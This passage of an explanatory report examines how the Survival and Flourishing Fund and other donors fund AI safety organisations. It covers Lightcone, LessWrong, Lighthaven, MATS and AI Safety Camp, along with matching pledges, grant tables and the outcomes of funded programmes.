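Samin's other complaint was that Lighthaven could help the companies whose work its donors fear. The venue had hosted an event at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke. Habryka had also said he would rent it to AI companies to recruit staff for capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. The retitled version of the post, *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, reports that some of Samin's friends regretted their donations when they heard about this policy.

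Habryka confirmed it, but said that he might charge such a company three or four times the usual price, or more. He argued that at a high enough price the company would lose more than it gained, and the profit would support Lightcone's other work. This is a fair answer to someone weighing the consequences, but it won't satisfy a donor who gave on the understanding that the venue would never do this.

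Training programmes face a larger version of the same problem, because people who learn how AI systems work can take jobs building more powerful ones. In his 2025 post, Mowshowitz was less sceptical of training than he had been the year before, mainly because he expected employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares and donate much of the proceeds, which would make it easier for new researchers to find funding. He also thought the leading AI companies might hire every strong safety candidate they could find. But he worried that training programmes would supply those companies with capabilities researchers too, and advised donors to choose programmes that take care to avoid this. He still guessed that training would get more money than it should. His top recommendation in any category was now Lightcone, with the same conflict of interest.

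Critics had earlier raised the objection with MATS. They also said that it was producing more researchers than there were jobs and filling the field with naive or overly deferential newcomers. MATS called all three concerns "real and important" in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*. On jobs, it pointed out that some alumni had started projects that were attracting funding and hiring people.

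On capabilities, MATS relied on the difference in size between the two fields. If a programme sent 80 graduates into a field of 1,000 safety researchers and 20 into a field of 20,000 capabilities researchers, safety research would grow by 8% and capabilities research by 0.1%. This is reassuring if what matters is the ratio of safety to capabilities research, but less so if the main danger is the speed of AI development, because the 20 graduates add to that speed however large their field is. Averages could also understate the effect of a few exceptional people.

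MATS has since grown from 15 participants to 175 and plans to expand another tenfold, according to the podcast BlueDot Stories. Some people in the field think funders have been too cautious about this growth. *AI safety undervalues founders* blames this caution partly on an influential 2022 memo, which warned that a mass movement would dilute the field's quality, and points out that the leading AI companies kept growing two- or threefold each year. But those companies can pay new staff from revenue and investment, while many MATS graduates will need a charity to hire them.

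## What did the funded programmes produce, and who pays for them now?

MATS has grown to 175 participants, but that number doesn't measure how many more people work on AI safety because of the programme. Counting graduates' later jobs wouldn't measure this either, because MATS selects strong applicants, some of whom would have found a mentor or a safety job without it. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one.

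The Survival and Flourishing Fund's records list no results, and because its grants are for general support, a grantee can mix the money with everything else it raises. If three donors give a programme $1 million each and it trains 100 people, the average cost is $30,000 a person, but no donor can tell from that average what their own million bought. If one of them hadn't given, the programme might have admitted 90 people, found another donor, or closed.

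In 2025 SFF recommended another $328,000 for the AI Standards Lab, which began at AI Safety Camp, and its partner organisation, but in 2026 it recommended only $48,000. AGI Inherent Non-Safety, the other camp project that SFF funded in 2024, is on neither later list under that name. Repeat funding counts slightly in the camp's favour, because it shows that assessors still thought a project promising. But it doesn't show what the project achieved with the money, and two projects are too few to give a success rate for a camp that has run many more.

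### LessWrong and Lighthaven in 2025

In its December 2025 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that LessWrong had almost twice as many visitors that year as in previous years, and about 65% more visits and page views. It warned that AI agents browsing the web had probably made the increase look about twice as large as it was. Growth also looks slower when the absolute figures are compared with those in the previous appeal. LessWrong had 4.2 million users and 22 million page views in 2025, up from about 3 million and 20 million a year, an increase of about 40% in users and 10% in views. However, the earlier figures are rounded and may cover a different period.

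New submissions more than tripled, largely because people were sending in AI-written text, much of which broke the site's rules. Lightcone built moderation tools that cut the time needed to process submissions by about 40%. Some donor money therefore went to keeping the forum readable rather than adding anything visitors would notice.

Lightcone's best example of using the forum and the venue together is Inkhaven, a residency at Lighthaven in November 2025 where 41 writers each published a post every day. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month. Their posts averaged 50 karma, the site's score from readers' votes, while everyone else's averaged 27.8. Lightcone put the net cost at around $50,000, mainly from lost rental income. Karma shows what LessWrong's readers liked, and those readers included the other residents.

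Lightcone also designed the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, written by the AI Futures Project. The site had about 5 million users and 10 million page views in 2025. Habryka claimed about 30% of the credit for Lightcone, while the AI Futures Project estimated Lightcone's share at closer to 15%. SFF also funds the AI Futures Project directly, so anyone adding up the results of its grants could easily count the scenario twice.

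Habryka estimated the value of that traffic in two ways. Buying 10 million page views through online advertising, at $2 a click, would have cost $20 million, while showing adverts to the same visitors, at $2 per thousand views, would have earned $20,000. Neither estimate depends on whether readers learned anything true. He thought the scenario had probably helped but said this was "certainly not obvious", and he considered its predictions about the speed of AI progress too aggressive.

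The Open Philanthropy surveys that Habryka had used as evidence the year before have a different weakness, which is how Open Philanthropy chose the respondents. Eli Rose, who worked on several of its grants to Lightcone, wrote in a comment reprinted by Lightcone Infrastructure that about 200 people answered in 2020 and about 350 in 2023, all by invitation. Open Philanthropy invited people whose work it valued, so anyone whom LessWrong had put off the field, or led into worse work, was unlikely to be asked. Rose still thought the surveys were good evidence that LessWrong had influenced careers in AI safety.

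He was less sure about the value of further donations. Users write most of the site, so he guessed that the benefit of extra money falls off perhaps 3 to 10 times more steeply than at most other grantees, which he called "a very made-up number". Another critic quoted in the appeal argued that many posts would otherwise have appeared on personal blogs, where they might have had more influence. If so, a busier LessWrong could add little or no good writing overall. This critic was happy to recommend donations to Lighthaven but not to the forum.

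Lighthaven came close to breaking even in 2025, as Habryka had forecast. It spent $3.6 million, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and took in $3.2 million. The $400,000 shortfall was half the previous year's, and Lightcone hopes to recover about $300,000 in property tax. Habryka again estimated the venue's value from what clients would be willing to pay, and got $4.12 million, about $500,000 more than Lighthaven spent.

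MATS, Lighthaven's most important client, booked the venue for five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of the venue's income. Some of what donors gave MATS for training therefore probably helped pay Lighthaven's mortgage, which makes it even harder to connect a particular grant with a result. MATS is now moving to its own space. Habryka expected this to disrupt bookings in 2026 but still forecast $100,000 to $200,000 more revenue than in 2025, because MATS paid less per day than almost any other client.

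Lightcone spent $3.1 million in 2025, after subtracting Lighthaven's income. About $1.7 million went to LessWrong and other projects, $400,000 covered the venue's shortfall, and $1 million paid interest postponed from 2024. Lightcone needed about $2 million to continue as before in 2026, and Habryka expected to shut it down if it raised less than $1.4 million. By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised, just above that minimum, though the total may not include gifts made by other routes.

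### Money that depends on other donors

Part of SFF's support for Lightcone now comes as a Matching Pledge, under which the Funder adds a set amount for each dollar a grantee raises elsewhere. Applicants who want a pledge name a baseline they would like to receive outright, a matching rate between 0.25x and 4x, and a target for outside donations. The largest pledge they can get is the rate multiplied by the target.

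The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* gives the example of an applicant with a baseline of $35,000, a rate of 2x and a target of $50,000. The largest possible pledge to this applicant is $100,000. The first $35,000 that SFF recommends is an outright grant, the next $100,000 is a pledge, and anything beyond that is also an outright grant.

| SFF recommends | Paid outright | To be matched | Donations needed to claim it all |
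|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $35,000 | $65,000 | $32,500 |
| $250,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

Applicants who accept this risk get a better chance of funding. The software calculates what each applicant would receive without matching. It then uses the Recommenders' valuations to work out how many times more valuable that money would be with the expected outside donations added, and multiplies the valuations by that ratio. If every dollar were equally useful and donors met the whole target, a $100,000 pledge at 1x would bring in another $100,000, so the multiplier would be 2. At 0.25x it would bring in $400,000, for a multiplier of 5, and at 4x the multiplier would be 1.25. Real multipliers are smaller because a group's later dollars usually do less good and SFF allows for pledges that go partly unclaimed.

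A donation can qualify even if the pledge did nothing to cause it, which is the scheme's weak point. The money must arrive after SFF announces the pledge and before the deadline, and it cannot come from the round's Funders, but the donor may have promised it earlier or never have heard of the pledge. A group with loyal supporters could therefore gain extra weight for money it would have raised anyway. SFF also wants pledges to make grantees less dependent on it and to let other donors influence how much each group receives, and those aims don't require every donation to be new.

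Matching pledges made up $9.7 million (28%) of the $34.33 million recommended in the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF's two records of Lightcone's pledge differ. Its announcement gives a total of $1,311,000 for Lightcone, including a $500,000 pledge at 0.25x, and notes a Speculation Grant of $150,000. Its running list shows $661,000 outright and $650,000 to be matched. The $650,000 is probably the pledge plus the Speculation Grant, since SFF says it made some Speculation Grants that year conditional on matching.

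The running list agrees with Lightcone's appeal. At a 0.25x match, Lightcone would need $2.6 million in donations to receive the full $650,000 pledge, and $2.6 million is the limit it gave. But Lightcone told donors that the match was 12.5%, worth at most $325,000, because Tallinn is still withholding half of what SFF recommends for Lightcone. If he also withholds half of the outright part, the $1.3 million recommendation would bring Lightcone at most about $656,000 in new money.

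### Which programmes SFF still funds

MATS got $289,000 in 2025, less than half its 2024 grant, and SFF doesn't list it for 2026. MATS may not have applied, and SFF was never its main supporter.

The table shows SFF's later recommendations for programmes and infrastructure discussed earlier. Where there are two figures, the second is to be matched.

| Organisation | 2025 | 2026, from Tallinn | 2026, from Moskovitz |
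|---|---|---|---|
| MATS Research | $289,000 | not listed | not listed |
| Tarbell | $583,000 + $200,000 | $807,000 | none |
| AI Safety Camp | $90,000 + $110,000 | $90,000 + $28,000 | $137,000 |
| PIBBSS | $20,000 + $994,000 | $82,000 + $482,000 | none |
| CEEALAR | not listed | $646,000 + $239,000 | none |
| Lightcone | $661,000 + $650,000 | $178,000 + $493,000 | $3,011,000 |
| CeSIA | not listed | $145,000 + $53,000 | none |
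| AI Safety Info | not listed | $81,000 + $26,000 | $81,000 |

Four of the six training programmes in SFF's 2024 results (Apart, Talos, Impact Academy and the Center for Law and AI Risk) are on neither list. However, Impact Academy was the receiving charity for the $336,000 that SFF recommended for the Singapore AI Safety Hub in 2025.

AI Safety Camp has done better. Its $200,000 in 2025 came entirely from the Freedom Track. Mowshowitz, who had praised the camp the year before, was again one of that track's three Recommenders. To claim the whole pledge, the camp had to raise $110,000 by the end of March 2026. Its 2026 recommendation includes $227,000 with no such condition, more than the $189,000 its tenth edition cost.

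The Freedom Track also recommended $1,002,000 of PIBBSS's $1,014,000 in 2025. Nearly all of this was a pledge, so PIBBSS needed $994,000 from other donors to receive it in full. Without those donations, it would have received less from SFF than MATS did.

### Moskovitz joins the round

When the Survival and Flourishing Fund opened its 2026 round, it named Tallinn as the only Funder. The final list also includes Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation, Good Ventures, had earlier stopped funding Lightcone.

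The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) doesn't label each sum with a donor, but its list makes the division fairly clear. Entries that name only Tallinn have one sum, sometimes with a pledge attached, while those that name Tallinn and Moskovitz have a second sum after the word "and". If the sums follow the order of the names, Tallinn accounts for about $34.1 million and Moskovitz for $29.0 million. The total of $63.1 million is close to the $63.64 million that SFF expects to distribute. SFF had forecast $14 million to $28 million for this round, so Tallinn's part alone exceeded the top of that range.

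On this reading, Lightcone's $3,011,000 comes from Moskovitz. It is a million dollars more than Lightcone had said it needed to keep running through 2026, and by far Moskovitz's largest grant in the round. His next largest is $1,723,000, for the Effective Institutions Project. Tallinn's arrangement to withhold half applies to his own donations, so it shouldn't reduce Lightcone's grant.

SFF's list gives no reason for the grant. The grant may reflect the Recommenders' opinion of Lightcone more than Moskovitz's, although he could have adjusted the result. The list names him personally, not Good Ventures, so the grant doesn't show that the foundation's adviser, Coefficient Giving, can recommend Lightcone again. In December 2025, Lightcone believed it was still on "some kind of blacklist" at Coefficient Giving.

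Once Lightcone has $3 million coming from someone else, Tallinn's Recommenders would see less use for additional money, so his smaller contribution doesn't necessarily mean that he values Lightcone less.

### New sources of grants

Lightcone now distributes grants too. In 2025 it absorbed the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, one of the two regranters SFF had supported in 2024. In 2026 Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a platform that uses the S-Process but is meant to run a round every three months. He expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The tentative funders included Moskovitz, who would give about $5 million, and Tallinn, who would give $10 million only if others also put in $10 million.

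The same two men fund Lightcone through SFF. Habryka has acknowledged the conflict of interest in running a fund that could pay his own organisation, and said in 2025 that he hadn't felt comfortable applying to one of Lightcone's earlier grant programmes. Even with that restraint, applicants to Lightcone Commons may hesitate to criticise Lightcone.

Both SFF and Lightcone Commons are much smaller than Coefficient Giving. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest whose figures are often best guesses, estimated that Coefficient gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and would give $1 billion in 2026. Its estimates for SFF were $35 million in 2025 and $30 million in 2026. SFF has since recommended more than twice that 2026 estimate in its main round.

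People seeking small grants have lost one of their oldest sources. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported individuals and new projects, is closing. Since 2017 it has made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. EA Funds is starting a Transformative AI Fund with a new team and a partly different remit. The new fund has about $1 million so far, enough for about 23 grants of the old fund's average size, and hopes to raise much more.
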